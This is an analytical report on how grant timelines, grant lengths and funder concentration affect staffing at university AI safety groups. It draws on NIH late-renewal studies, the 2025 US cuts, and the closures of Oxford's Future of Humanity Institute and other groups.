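The Alignment Project accepted applications from 30 July to 10 September 2025. The UK AI Security Institute planned to choose a shortlist by 17 September. Shortlisted applicants would then have four weeks to develop a full proposal with a research sponsor. The sponsor, an expert from the institute, would help with the plan and the budget but have no vote on the result. The institute promised decisions between 5 and 19 November, eight to ten weeks after the first deadline.

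The UK AI Security Institute used a similar process for an earlier programme, the Challenge Fund, which offered £50,000 to £200,000 per project. The institute's *Grants* page gives the planned times.

| Programme | Reply to first form | Writing the full proposal | Final decision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge Fund, 2025 | 2–4 weeks | About 2 weeks | Within 4 weeks | Up to 10 weeks |
| Alignment Project, 2025 | 1 week after deadline | 4 weeks | 3–5 weeks | 8–10 weeks |
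| Coefficient Giving, technical AI safety, 2025 | 2 weeks | 6 weeks suggested | About 2 months | About 4 months |
| NSF, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, 2023 | No outline stage | 3 months from call to deadline | 5 months to announcement | 8 months |

The NSF row shows what happened, while the other three show what the funders planned. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* reports that the British government announced the Alignment Project's awards in February 2026, during the AI Impact Summit in India. That was about three months after the project had planned to make its decisions, although the winners may have heard privately much earlier.

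The UK AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, so applicants had less than an 8% chance of funding at the start and about a 59% chance once shortlisted. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals.

Much of the time saved came from the short first form. More than 700 applicants were rejected without writing a full proposal, and the experts had only about 100 to read in depth. In NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program, every applicant wrote a full proposal, and reviewers had to assess all those that met NSF's rules.

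The winners included economists at Yale and MIT studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control, and physicists at Stanford trying to make AI training more predictable. Established professors like these may already have students or postdocs who can start work at once. Starting quickly is harder for a new professor who hasn't hired anyone yet.

### How can a group hire in two weeks?

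Under the published timetable, the first project meeting was due within two weeks of signing the funding agreement. At the institute's webinar for applicants in August 2025, several applicants asked how this could work. One pointed out that two weeks was too short to recruit anybody, and that any delay would take time from a project lasting only 4 to 18 months. Another asked whether to budget for postdocs at all, or mostly for the professor's own time.

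The UK AI Security Institute said that applicants could build recruitment into their timeline, and that it wouldn't reject a strong proposal just because the group needed to hire. It had no preference between paying for postdocs and a professor's time. It preferred projects to start soon after signing, but would try to accommodate a later date, such as March 2026, if there was a good reason. New faculty members who were still hiring could ask for a delay. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* (UK AI Security Institute, 2025) also says that the two-week start should "ideally" happen.

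A later start is better for staff, because a group that recruits before the project begins can employ the postdoc for the whole project.

The institute pays monthly in arrears, after the university has reported on its progress, and makes advance payments only in exceptional cases. The university must therefore pay a postdoc's first salary from its own funds and claim the money back. Most universities can manage that, but a finance office may want to see the signed agreement before letting the PI advertise a job.

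Even a group that did all this well couldn't count on applying again, because the UK AI Security Institute later said a similar programme in 2026 was unlikely.

### A hiring calendar

Suppose a professor has a grant starting on 1 January but nobody to do the work. The university takes a few weeks to approve the post, advertises it for a month, and spends another month on interviews. The successful candidate then has to finish a current job or a doctorate, and perhaps get a visa. Six months is a realistic estimate for all this, so the postdoc arrives on 1 July.

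The table shows how much of the grant is left and when the PI would need to apply for more money to get a decision by the day it ends. It uses Coefficient Giving's planned decision time of four months and NSF's average of six and a half months.

| | 12-month grant | 36-month grant |
|---|---|---|
| Postdoc arrives | After 6 months | After 6 months |
| Research months left | 6 | 30 |
| Share of the grant left | 50% | 83% |
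| Last date to send Coefficient Giving an outline | 2 months after the postdoc arrives | 26 months after the postdoc arrives |
| Last date to send NSF a proposal | 2 weeks before the postdoc arrives | 23½ months after the postdoc arrives |

The longer grant lasts three times as long as the 12-month grant but gives the postdoc five times as many months of research. With the 12-month grant, the PI has to apply to NSF for the next grant before the postdoc starts work, so the proposal can't include any of the postdoc's results. Coefficient Giving's faster process allows time for two months of results, which is probably still too little for a paper. At the university where successful NSF proposals had a 395-day wait, the PI would have had to apply about a month before the 12-month grant began.

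A postdoc on a six-month contract who needs six months to find their next job would have to start looking on the day they arrived, and many good candidates wouldn't move to another city for a contract that short.

King's College London's project on mechanism design for alignment would end when its postdoc's contract does if it began in March 2026 and runs for the recommended maximum of 24 months. On those dates, a postdoc who started on the latest date allowed would have missed the first six months but still have 75% of the project left. The same delay would use up all of a six-month project.

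The calculation overstates the damage in some ways. The professor and any existing students can work on the project during the first six months. The group also hasn't spent the postdoc's salary for that time, and some funders would allow a no-cost extension. The Alignment Project was stricter, requiring groups to finish within the agreed period and to warn the institute if they might be late.

A group can also avoid most of the lost research time by keeping the same postdoc across grants. If a PI won three 12-month grants in a row and hired a new postdoc for each, the group would get 18 months of postdoc research in three years. If the first postdoc stayed and each renewal arrived on time, it would get 30 months, the same as with a single three-year grant.

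Fast and slow grants suit different hiring needs. A professor whose postdoc has five months left on a contract can apply to a funder that decides in three or four months, and a 12-month grant would then pay for a full year of work by someone who already knows the project. Most NSF applicants wouldn't get a decision in time. To build a new team, the professor would probably do better with a three- or four-year federal grant, even after an eight-month wait, as long as other funding covers the existing staff in the meantime.

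PIs can also save time by naming a current student who is about to graduate as the future postdoc, if the university allows it, or by advertising early and making the offer conditional on funding. Some groups have a nonprofit hire staff for them. Conditional offers shift some of the risk to the candidate, who may have to turn down a secure job before the funding is confirmed. The best candidates are the most likely to have a secure job offer, so a group that saves three months this way may lose the person it most wanted to hire.

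## What happens to research staff when a grant lapses?

A group usually starts to lose people before its money runs out, because staff look for other jobs while they wait for news of the next grant. If the grant comes late, some will already have left. The best evidence comes from American biomedicine, where economists have used payroll, tax and census records to track staff at laboratories whose funding came late.

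### The months around the end date

Suppose a PI's only grant ends on 31 December and she has applied to renew it. By September she has heard nothing, so she puts off replacing a research assistant who left in the summer. Her postdoc's contract also ends on 31 December, so he starts applying for jobs. In October the university warns him that it may have no money for his post. (In Britain a fixed-term contract normally ends on its date without further notice.) He accepts an offer in November. The renewal arrives on 1 April, after a three-month gap in funding, and the PI needs another six months to replace him, so the project goes nine months without a postdoc.

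Tham (2023), in *Science, interrupted*, found a similar pattern in the spending records of laboratories at American universities. He compared 237 late renewals, which came more than 30 days after the old grant ended, with 812 that arrived on time. All were R01s, the main grants that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) gives for running a laboratory. An R01 lasts four or five years, and PIs usually apply to renew it one or two years before it ends.

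About three months before the grant's end date, labs whose only R01 was about to lapse began to spend less than labs whose grants were renewed on time. In the worst month they spent 96% less, and they took about nine months after the end date to catch up. In the first month after the grant ended, they paid 87% fewer people from their NIH grants. PIs with several grants paid 22% fewer people, but their total spending stayed stable because they could draw on their other grants.

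PIs holding back spending may explain only a little of the early difference. NIH lets PIs ask to spend money up to 90 days before a new grant begins, so labs that knew their renewal was coming could start spending early. A university administrator told Tham that PIs did this quite often, but few saved money from an old grant for later.

People who disappear from a grant's payroll may still be employed by the university, paid from its own funds, which Tham couldn't see. But the administrator said it was easier to get university money for essentials such as live animals than for salaries, and that a PI in difficulty might have to shrink the lab. A year after the end date, postdocs from late single-grant labs were still 13 percentage points less likely than those from on-time labs to be on any grant's payroll. The difference was 6 points for graduate students and 5 for research staff.

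Tham found no clear fall in publications. PIs may have used the time to write, or universities may have covered some of the missing funding. Papers also take a long time to appear, so a few lost months are hard to see in annual counts.

A no-cost extension can delay all this, but a PI who has used it has less protection later. Late renewals were more common among NIH grants that had run for six years, which were probably five-year awards that the PIs had already extended by a year.

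### Where the staff went

Tham and colleagues then tracked individuals by matching university payroll records with tax returns, unemployment insurance records, the 2020 census and publications. The payroll records come from 33 universities that received about a third of federal research money, according to Good Science Project's *The Value of Stability in Scientific Funding*.

NIH eventually renewed every grant in the study, including the roughly one in five it renewed late. Comparing labs with late and on-time renewals is therefore much fairer than comparing labs that won grants with labs that lost them. Staff in the two groups were also similar beforehand in demographics, jobs and publications.

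The researchers used a method called difference-in-differences. They measured how much the staff's employment changed in labs whose funding was late, then subtracted the change in on-time labs over the same period, because many of the departures from late-funded labs would have happened anyway. The difference between the two changes is the effect of the delay, as long as the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

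In on-time labs, the share of staff with no job in the United States rose by about 8 percentage points, from 4.2% to 12.3%. In late labs with a single grant, the delay added about 3 points to that rise, or about three more people without a US job for every 100 staff. The paper's reported increase of almost 40% is those 3 points divided by the 8-point rise in on-time labs.

| Staff affected by a late renewal | Estimated effect |
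|---|---|
| Everyone in single-grant labs | 3 points more likely to have no US job |
| PhD students and postdocs in single-grant labs | 6.1 points more likely |
| US-born staff in single-grant labs | 3.5 points more likely |
| Single-grant staff still earning in the US | Earnings about 20% lower |
| Professors | No effect on employment |
| Staff in labs with several grants | No effect on employment |

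The study counted people as having no US job if they didn't appear in American tax and earnings records. That would include both a postdoc who moved to a good job in Toronto and one who was out of work in Boston. To tell these cases apart, the researchers looked for people in the 2020 census, and concluded that about half of those who had lost US jobs had left the country, apparently for good. Those affected were also less likely to keep publishing.

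Visa rules can't be the main reason for the departures, because the effect on US-born staff was slightly larger than the average. The rules may still explain some departures, since someone on an H-1B visa generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country.

The fall in earnings rules out the explanation that late money nudged people into better-paid work. The researchers found no lasting shift to industry, and people who weren't professors had the largest pay losses. One PI they interviewed said the lab had "lost some really good people".

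Gaps of more than 90 days did no more harm than shorter ones. Most of the damage may happen early, because once a postdoc has accepted another job, a further two months of delay makes no difference to the lab. If so, money that arrives two months into a gap will often be too late to keep people. The researchers probably had fewer long gaps to study, though, so they could have missed a modest difference.

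These effects are real but fairly small. Tham and colleagues estimated that funding delays accounted for 5% of the cases in which research staff in their sample had no US job. Most people in labs with delayed funding stayed employed.

The study leaves out grants that NIH never renewed, and those lapses are likely to do more harm. *National Institutes of Health Funding Gaps for Principal Investigators* (Gillen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2023) looked at 39,944 researchers with NIH awards and found that gaps in a PI's funding typically lasted two to three years. Better-funded PIs had fewer and shorter gaps. Postdocs on one-year contracts can't get through a two-year gap the way a tenured professor can.

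### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

Since early 2025, American researchers have also had active grants cancelled or frozen, which is harsher than a lapse. NIH rarely terminated grants before then, and mostly for misconduct or other serious violations, according to *The ship is going down and we are powerless*, a survey of researchers in NIH training programmes. Oliveira et al. (2026) report in *How the 2025 NIH grant terminations varied by researchers' demographic groups* that NIH cancelled 2,291 active projects in 2025 and froze another 1,534. They argue that students, postdocs and assistant professors are among the most vulnerable because they typically rely on a single grant.

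NIH awarded 24% fewer R01s in 2025, or 1,319 fewer than expected, according to ITIF's *US Brain Drain Threatens Scientific and Biopharmaceutical Leadership*. A PI who lost a grant that year therefore had a worse chance of replacing it than most PIs in the tax-record study.

The news site STAT surveyed nearly 1,000 NIH grantees about a year after funding cuts began. Healthcare Brew's *A year into funding cuts, where do NIH researchers stand?* (2026) reports that 35% had all their money back, 26% had some and 27% had none. Chemistry World's *US researchers are advising students not to enter academia* reports that in a Boston Globe survey of 367 NIH grantees in Massachusetts, most had delayed hiring, a third had laid people off and more than one in six had lost researchers to institutions abroad.

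A lab may not regain its staff even if its funding is restored. When Riddle (2026) visited the Harvard lab of computational biologist Sean Eddy, Eddy still had his job, but the lab was empty. In Michigan Public's *Researchers say the Trump administration is finding new ways to punish science* (2026), Eddy, who is 60, estimated that the loss had set his lab back a decade, and he didn't expect to recover from it at his career stage.

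Surveys of younger researchers suggest that uncertainty affects even people whose own grants have survived. In March 2025, Azoulay, Sadun and Scur asked 916 biomedical PhD students and postdocs about their plans and how they had felt six months earlier, for *Before the Exodus?*. The share who thought they were likely to stay in academia had fallen by 22 percentage points. Agarwal's *Study Shows Early-Career Scientists in the U.S. Are Rethinking Their Future* reports a fall from 66% to 44%, though the abstract of *Before the Exodus?* puts the later figure at "barely half". Respondents may have misremembered how they used to feel, but *Before the Exodus?* checked the answers against interviews that a quarter of them had given before the end of 2024.

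Two surveys cover fields nearer to computer science. In *Existential dread* (2026), American physicists described slow reviews and declined renewals, and students and postdocs were unsure how long their funding would last. In *The Early Career Astrobiology Workforce Under Strain Survey Evidence from 2025-2026* (2026), more than half of the respondents at every career level said that late government funding had affected their careers. But when asked about one delayed NASA funding call, 57% reported no effect or were neutral.

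This evidence is weaker than the tax records. People who have lost funding are more likely to answer a survey about it, and none of these surveys has a comparison group like the on-time labs. People who plan to leave academia also may not do so. The cuts coincided with tighter visa rules and political attacks on universities, so some of the pessimism has little to do with grants ending. The Massachusetts layoffs are probably the most useful finding for a PI, because they are actual job losses rather than predictions.

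### Does this apply to AI safety groups?

The order of events is probably similar in university AI safety groups, because their staff depend on grants in the same way as the staff in Tham's sample. The median single-grant team in that sample had four people, which is about the size of many professors' groups.

The biggest difference is that staff who can train and test language models may be able to get a job at an AI company for several times a postdoc's salary, or join a nonprofit research organisation. A lapsed grant is therefore less likely to leave them out of work.

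This is better for the staff but may be worse for the group. A biologist with few alternatives might wait three months for a renewal, while an AI researcher with an offer from a company has less reason to wait. The 3-point estimate also misses such departures, since a postdoc who left Berkeley for an AI company in San Francisco would still have an American job and wouldn't be counted. Nobody seems to have measured how many people leave AI safety groups when a grant ends. A reasonable guess is that fewer become unemployed than in biomedicine and more leave the university. If they keep working on safety elsewhere, the field loses less than the group does.

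AI safety grants are usually shorter than R01s. An R01 also has an established route to renewal, whereas the programme behind an AI safety grant may have closed by the time a group wants to apply again. Staff therefore face end dates more often, and their group usually has to find a new funder rather than wait for late money from an existing one. Grants from private foundations aren't delayed when Congress fails to pass a budget on time, which is a common cause of late R01s.

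A lapse may also reduce a group's access to computing. Tham found that in labs whose only grant was late, payments to outside suppliers fell by 93% at their lowest and recovered more slowly than spending on staff. Biology labs use this money for equipment and chemicals, but an AI group may spend most of it on computing time. Even if a university keeps a postdoc on the payroll through a gap, the postdoc might be unable to run large experiments.

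### The odds of staying funded for ten years

The shorter the grant, the more often a PI has to renew it to keep the same people. Suppose each renewal independently has a 70% chance of success. Ten years on two-year grants takes four renewals after the first award, so the chance of getting through without a funding gap is 0.7⁴, or 24%. Five-year grants take only one renewal, so the chance is 70%.

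| Grant length | Renewals needed | Chance of ten years if each has 70% odds | If each has 90% odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 9 | 4% | 39% |
| 2 years | 4 | 24% | 66% |
| 3 years | 3 | 34% | 73% |
| 5 years | 1 | 70% | 90% |

Two-year grants would have to be renewed 91% of the time to give staff the same chance of ten years' funding as five-year grants renewed 70% of the time. This matters most to research scientists, who may hope to stay in a group for a decade. A postdoc who arrives at the start of a two-year grant and plans to leave when it ends doesn't need a renewal.

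The 70% is an assumption, and the true odds vary between groups. If half of all groups had a 90% chance at each renewal and the other half had 50%, the average would still be 70%, but about 36% of groups on two-year grants would last ten years instead of 24%. Weak groups would mostly disappear early, leaving the strong ones, which is partly what renewals are for. Funders might also be choosier about five-year renewals because they cost more. Even so, two-year grants at 70% odds would give a group a better chance of lasting ten years only if funders approved fewer than 24% of five-year renewals.

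A second grant greatly reduces the risk that a PI loses all funding at once. If a PI has two grants up for renewal, each with an independent 70% chance of success, there is a 49% chance that both are renewed, a 42% chance that only one is, and a 9% chance that neither is. With only one grant, the chance of losing everything is 30%. If one of the two grants fails, the PI will probably have to let somebody go, but can choose whom to keep and can move people between projects.

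Even successful PIs can have a year in which every grant application fails. A prominent researcher told the Good Science Project that they applied for ten R01s in one year and won none, then revised them and won three in a row the next year. The researcher estimated that each application had about a 20% chance of success. At those odds, ten independent applications would all fail about 11% of the time, so a good scientist could have such a year through bad luck alone.

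### Several grants from one funder

Having two grants reduces the risk of losing both to 9% only if the renewal decisions are independent, and in AI safety they often aren't. Suppose both grants come from the same foundation, and there is a 20% chance that it stops funding this kind of research and renews neither. If it continues, each grant has an 87.5% chance of renewal. Each grant's overall chance is still 70% (80% of 87.5%), but the chance of losing both is much higher than 9%.

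| Number of grants | All fail, independent funders | All fail, one funder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 21% |
| 3 | 3% | 20% |
| 4 | 1% | 20% |

Each new grant makes the group much safer when its funders are independent. A single funder can end every grant with one decision, so the risk of losing them all never falls below 20%, however many grants the PI wins.

*Life at the replication fork*, a biochemist's memoir, describes one such lapse. He had six grants when he moved to Boulder, Colorado. Ten years later, a run of his applications to the same NIH panel fell short, and he had no funding for the first time in nearly 40 years. NIH had reorganised its panels, so no other panel could review his area any longer. He knew his department would support his three graduate students until they finished, but he also employed a large professional staff.

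Labs with several NIH grants did well in the tax-record study, even though all the grants came from one agency. When one grant was late, the others continued, so a PI could move staff onto them for a few months. An AI safety group with two Coefficient Giving grants that end in different years has the same protection against a late decision, but much less against a change in Coefficient Giving's priorities.

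NIH's 27 institutes and centres manage their own budgets, and AI safety has no equivalent spread of funding. Delays can differ widely between institutes. In the 1996 financial year, when the government shut down twice, more than 40% of the National Cancer Institute's grant renewals were late, compared with just over 10% at the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases.

A group can also have fewer independent funders than its list of grants suggests. For example, Open Philanthropy paid for part of NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme, so a PI with grants from both did not have two fully separate backers. Funders also tend to consult the same small group of experts, so if those experts lose interest in a line of research, several applications may fail together. Many of the field's donors made their fortunes in technology, so a fall in technology shares or cryptocurrency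 could reduce several budgets at once.

Losing a grant is harder on staff when other labs lose theirs at the same time. In Tham and colleagues' data, nearly 80% of R01 renewals were on time, so a postdoc whose lab's renewal was late had a fair chance of finding a funded lab nearby. If the main AI safety funder withdrew, other groups would lose money too, and few could take on anyone new. Universities also have less money to spare when many grants fail at once. In March 2025, as the federal cuts began, the University of Pennsylvania froze hiring and the University of California stopped new faculty and staff searches, according to *Early career researcher responses to 2025 United States federal science funding disruptions*. Both universities have recently advertised AI safety research posts, so a group at either one might have needed bridge funding just when its university was short of money.

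The closest precedent for a main funder withdrawing is from the 1970s. The US Department of Defense had been the most important funder of university research in the physical sciences and engineering, but under political pressure it cut this funding by nearly two-thirds by the mid-1970s. *Retreating from Science* (Gross, Sampat and Zhang, 2026) found that early-career scientists who had defence funding in 1970 were more likely than their peers to leave universities, and that many went to industry. The numbers of university scientists and new PhDs also fell.

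That case is fifty years old, and the cuts were much larger than a single late renewal. It still seems a better guide than the NIH study to what would happen if Coefficient Giving left AI safety, because it involved a dominant funder and people companies wanted to hire. Some of the scientists who left became more likely to patent, so they were still doing useful work. But science-based innovation in the related technologies seems to have fallen overall, so the work that companies gained didn't make up for what universities lost.

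## Why have some university groups shrunk or closed?

A university group can shrink or close even when funders are still willing to pay for it. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, one of the first academic groups to work on AI safety, closed in 2024 without having spent much of its largest grant. Two related Oxford centres have also left or closed since 2021. Other groups lost money because a funder collapsed or the US government stopped paying.

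### The Future of Humanity Institute's early years

Most of what is known about the Future of Humanity Institute comes from people who liked it. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) is a history by one of its first researchers, who warns that his report is neither complete nor unbiased. *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, by the journalist Ough, includes interviews with staff and some criticism from outsiders. The magazine that published Ough's article receives money from Coefficient Giving, which was also the institute's most important funder.

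The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the institute in 2005 with enough money for three years. The money came from James Martin, a technology entrepreneur who had given Oxford more than £70 million. Besides Bostrom, the institute had only three salaried researchers at first, all on temporary contracts.

It soon needed other funding. Its first major project, from 2006 to 2008, was an EU-funded study of the ethics of enhancing human abilities. The staff produced what the grant required and tried to keep some time for questions they cared about more, such as threats to humanity's survival. From 2013 to 2016, the reinsurance company Amlin paid £0.9 million for research on whether insurers relied too heavily on the same catastrophe models. Sandberg describes the work as useful but not a natural fit.

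Sandberg also quotes an explanation from the institute's early period that, without enough private donations, it had to "chase academic funding pots" and do less relevant work. The writer worried that donors would then see this work as a reason not to give. A group can get stuck this way, because the grants that keep its staff employed make it less attractive to the funders it wants most.

The institute kept publishing despite its short grants, producing 40 journal papers and 43 articles and book chapters between November 2005 and July 2007. Sandberg's complaint is about what the staff worked on, though he concedes that the early research included widely cited work on the institute's core subjects.

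The Oxford Martin School, which managed Martin's gift, provided about 60% of the institute's income up to 2016, and Amlin and private donors provided about 20% each. Sandberg's figures imply that these sources gave only about £4.2 million in total, or roughly £400,000 a year. In 2014 Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a bestseller about the dangers of advanced AI, and larger grants followed. They included $1.8 million from the Future of Life Institute, €2 million from the European Research Council, and £1.6 million from Open Philanthropy in 2017.

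### A £13.3 million grant that was hard to spend

In 2018 the institute won a grant worth up to three times its income from those early sources. The Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) called it the largest donation in the history of the university's philosophy faculty, which housed the institute. The donors committed £6 million at the start and set the rest aside for recruiting staff.

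Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* gives a slightly higher maximum, £13,428,434 over three years. As of the funder's last update, in January 2021, it had committed $12,250,810, with the remainder "conditional on successful hiring". At $1.30 to the pound, that is about 70% of the maximum. According to Sandberg, a large part of the grant remained unspent because the faculty had little administrative capacity for hiring and later stopped hiring.

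A grant like this is difficult to spend on time even without a freeze. Suppose the £7.3 million for recruitment was enough to employ 30 people for three years at £80,000 a year each. If the institute hired ten people a year at a steady pace, the average recruit would have worked for only 18 months by the end of year three, and half the money would be left. If hiring stopped after two years, more than half would be left. With a no-cost extension, the institute could use the rest to keep its staff on after year three, but a funder that releases money only when somebody is hired may never pay the rest.

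The institute grew quickly for a while. It started a two-year programme for early-career researchers and scholarships for doctoral students, and it reached about 40 staff shortly before the pandemic. Ough reports that it had become larger than the faculty, and most of its researchers weren't philosophers.

The faculty still had to process the institute's appointments and grants. In one case both the funder and the university had approved a small grant, but the institute's administrators had to read and write 308 emails before they could use the money. They jokingly named this amount of work "the Oxford". Even at three minutes an email, it would take about 15 hours, or two working days.

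### The hiring freeze

In 2020 the faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising. It sometimes allowed exceptions, but each had to be negotiated separately. Every former staff member Ough interviewed believed that the freeze and other new rules were meant to restrict the institute's work. The faculty's chair declined to comment to him.

The institute could lose money that a funder was ready to give. Jan Kulveit, a researcher there, had led a project that forecast the first wave of Covid-19, and wanted to expand it worldwide. A philanthropic funder offered to pay, partly so the project could employ outside software engineers. The university found the grant too difficult to accept, and the expansion never happened.

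Open Philanthropy continued to offer support after the freeze began. In 2021 it recommended $3,121,861 over two years for the institute's early-career programmes. It also recommended $400,000 for administration, sent through an outside charity. Open Philanthropy lists eight grants to the institute, worth about $20.4 million in total.

Short contracts made the freeze much more damaging. Sandberg estimates that perhaps 30% of the institute's staff were offered an extension when their first contract ended. Suppose a group has 40 staff on two-year contracts with evenly spread end dates, extends 30% of the contracts as they end, and can't hire anyone new. After two years it would have 12 people left, compared with about 21 if the contracts lasted three years. A real group would probably try to extend more contracts during a freeze, but some staff would also leave early because they could see it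 shrinking.

The institute's staff numbers fell quickly and by June 2022 were back to their 2017 level, partly because a whole team had left to form an independent organisation. Tanya Singh, who ran much of the institute's administration and sometimes worked 22-hour days, left that month. The faculty replaced her with a part-time administrator who covered a fraction of her hours.

Bostrom's suspension then made planning harder. In January 2023 a racist email he had written in 1996 became public, and he apologised. The university suspended him during an investigation and barred him from contacting his colleagues. One former employee told Ough that the university wouldn't discuss the institute's future with the remaining staff, because that was a matter for the director. In August the university concluded that Bostrom didn't hold racist views and that his apology was sincere, and he returned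 to work.

The institute's leaders discussed saving it by appointing a chief executive, joining one of Oxford's colleges, moving to the physics faculty, or leaving the university. None of this happened, partly because staff valued their connection with Oxford.

In late 2023 the philosophy faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher at the institute, told Ough that he learned of the closure in March 2024 from a university IT worker, who told him he would have to return his computer. The institute closed on 16 April.

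### Who was responsible for the closure?

Oxford has said little in public about why it closed the institute. Its spokesperson told the student newspaper Cherwell (*Institute accused of 'eugenics on steroids' shut down by Oxford University*) that the closure was a "difficult decision" and thanked the researchers for an important contribution, but gave no specific reason. The university was no more specific when Ough sent detailed questions, replying that it regularly considers the best structures for its research and had decided on closure after such a review.

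Bostrom says the university told him that it lacked the operational capacity to manage the institute, and that the 1996 email had nothing to do with the decision. Oxford hasn't contradicted this. In a statement quoted by the Oxford Times, Bostrom blamed "a pressure to conform" and "death by bureaucracy".

The faculty also had some reason to be frustrated. It criticized the institute's staff for travelling without risk assessments and for using Gmail instead of the university's email system. The institute once forgot to cancel a SIM card it had bought for a visitor, so the faculty had to pay the monthly bills. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former manager at the institute, has written that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative".

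Some of the criticism came from current staff. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who led the early-career programme, resigned in August 2021 with a letter that praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but said he delegated badly and neglected relations with the university. The letter reached the faculty, though Cotton-Barratt hadn't sent it there. Bostrom told Ough that it set the institute back by about a year.

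Sandberg also puts part of the blame on the institute, writing that it invested too little in university politics, made serious mistakes in communicating with other parts of Oxford, and kept an informal structure for too long as it grew.

The university's explanation, a lack of capacity, is a believable reason why the philosophy faculty might have wanted to stop hosting the institute, because a philosophy faculty isn't set up to employ dozens of computer scientists, biologists and policy researchers. It explains less well why nobody else at Oxford took the institute on, since a funder was willing to pay for administration and the institute's leaders were looking for another home within the university.

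### Long grants and short contracts

Sandberg draws two lessons about money and jobs that seem to conflict. The first is that long-term funding with fewer restrictions on research topics is worth more than a large sum. The institute's history supports this fairly well. It had to take on less relevant projects when money was scarce, and when it had plenty, it couldn't hire people quickly enough to use it. If the 2018 grant had offered half as much money over twice as long, the institute might have done more with it.

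But a longer grant probably wouldn't have saved the institute. The 2018 money was already fairly unrestricted, and the freeze blocked new appointments regardless of how many years of funding remained.

The second lesson is that contracts of two or three years were useful. Sandberg says firing somebody at Oxford is practically impossible, so the institute could take a chance on unusual candidates only with fixed-term contracts. He adds that short contracts attracted people who loved the work more than they wanted a secure career.

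This is a manager's view of short contracts, and the 30% figure doesn't show that they worked well. It is a rough estimate that doesn't distinguish people the institute wanted to lose from those who would have left for better jobs. Some posts, such as those in the two-year early-career programme, were also due to end anyway. A candidate with children or a mortgage might have turned down a two-year contract despite loving the work just as much.

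Short contracts also make it easy for an employer to end a job, a problem Sandberg doesn't discuss. The employer here was the university, not Bostrom. The institute could use short contracts to part with people who didn't suit it, but the faculty could also close the institute by declining to renew anyone's contract. With permanent contracts, the university would have had to justify redundancies or find staff other work, which might at least have slowed the closure.

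The Future of Humanity Institute used short contracts by choice as well as because its grants were short, so longer grants alone might not have given most of its staff longer contracts. A group with long-term funding can still start people on short contracts and then offer the best of them longer ones.

Many former staff found other work in the field. Ough reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher, moved to the Oxford Martin School to work on AI governance, Stuart Armstrong helped start an AI safety company, and Sandberg joined a new research centre on the long-term future. These are some of the institute's best-known researchers, and it is harder to find out what happened to junior or administrative staff.

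### Why the Centre for the Governance of AI left Oxford

The Centre for the Governance of AI, or GovAI, studies how governments and companies should manage AI. It grew out of a group at Yale and a programme that Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, started at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2017. It became the institute's largest team and left Oxford in 2021 to become an independent nonprofit.

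The immediate reason for the move was that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, offered Dafoe a senior role, and Oxford told the centre he couldn't hold both appointments. The centre's status at Oxford depended on his post there, according to its announcement, *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit*. The centre had already considered setting up a nonprofit, because it expected one to involve much less administration and most of its members were based outside Oxford.

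Sandberg says the team left for a different reason, to escape the faculty's bureaucratic restrictions. Both accounts could be true, since a group happy with its host might have looked for a new director instead. But the announcement is better evidence of what prompted the decision, because the centre published it at the time.

Garfinkel, then GovAI's acting director, wrote in its report on 2021 that the centre had raised $3.8 million and that leaving Oxford had given it more flexibility in hiring, fundraising and starting new programmes. Open Philanthropy, whose money had been hard to spend at Oxford, was among the donors and could now support some of the same people directly. GovAI now has offices in Washington and London, and more than 100 people a year take part in its full-time fellowships.

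GovAI didn't immediately offer longer contracts after becoming independent. *Research Fellows*, an undated GovAI advertisement, offered two-year terms that could be renewed, much like a university postdoc. The pay was better, at £60,000 to £80,000 for people in Oxford. Even £60,000 is more than the maximum for any of the University of Oxford's AI safety posts in the 2025 and 2026 sample described earlier. More recently, GovAI offered three former research scholars "more permanent roles", according to its 2025 annual report.

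The move also removed some protections. A university can sometimes find a researcher another post or cover a late grant from its own budget. A small nonprofit has to keep its own reserves, and if its main donor leaves, everyone's job is at risk. So far, the move seems to have benefited GovAI's staff overall.

### The Global Priorities Institute

The Global Priorities Institute closed at the end of July 2025, after seven years at Oxford. It studied how to do the most good, mainly through philosophy, economics and psychology. Some of its work was on AI safety, including how to design AI systems that won't resist being switched off.

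The Global Priorities Institute's closing notice gives no reason, and no other reliable explanation seems to be public. The closure may not be connected with that of the Future of Humanity Institute, although the philosophy faculty housed both. While the Global Priorities Institute was still open, Ough cited it as a similar group that had managed to survive the faculty's bureaucracy, and described it as less eccentric and easier for other academics to understand.

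The Global Priorities Institute's funding history doesn't establish why it closed either. The institute began with £2 million from Open Philanthropy and a promise of another £2 million from two private donors, according to the EA Forum's *Global Priorities Institute*. In 2021 Open Philanthropy recommended a further £2,391,333 over four years. That grant would have ended in about 2025, when the institute closed, which might suggest that the money ran out.

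However, Open Philanthropy supported the institute again in February 2023 and later recommended two more grants, together worth £2,395,000, for its running costs. The institute may have closed because it couldn't replace this money, because its leaders wanted to do something else, or because Oxford no longer wanted to host it. The matching dates don't show which explanation is right.

### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

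Funders can also fail. Sam Bankman-Fried and colleagues at his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, paid for the FTX Future Fund, which opened in February 2022. It planned to give away at least $100 million in its first year, much of it to reduce risks from AI and pandemics. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. The fund's staff resigned and warned that it probably could not honour many of the grants it had promised.

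According to its grant list, the fund recommended $1.5 million for Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell, and his students and collaborators to work on the theory of AI alignment. It also recommended $100,000 to pay for research assistants over three years to help Claudia Shi, a PhD student working on AI safety at Columbia. It is unclear how much of either grant the fund had paid before the collapse.

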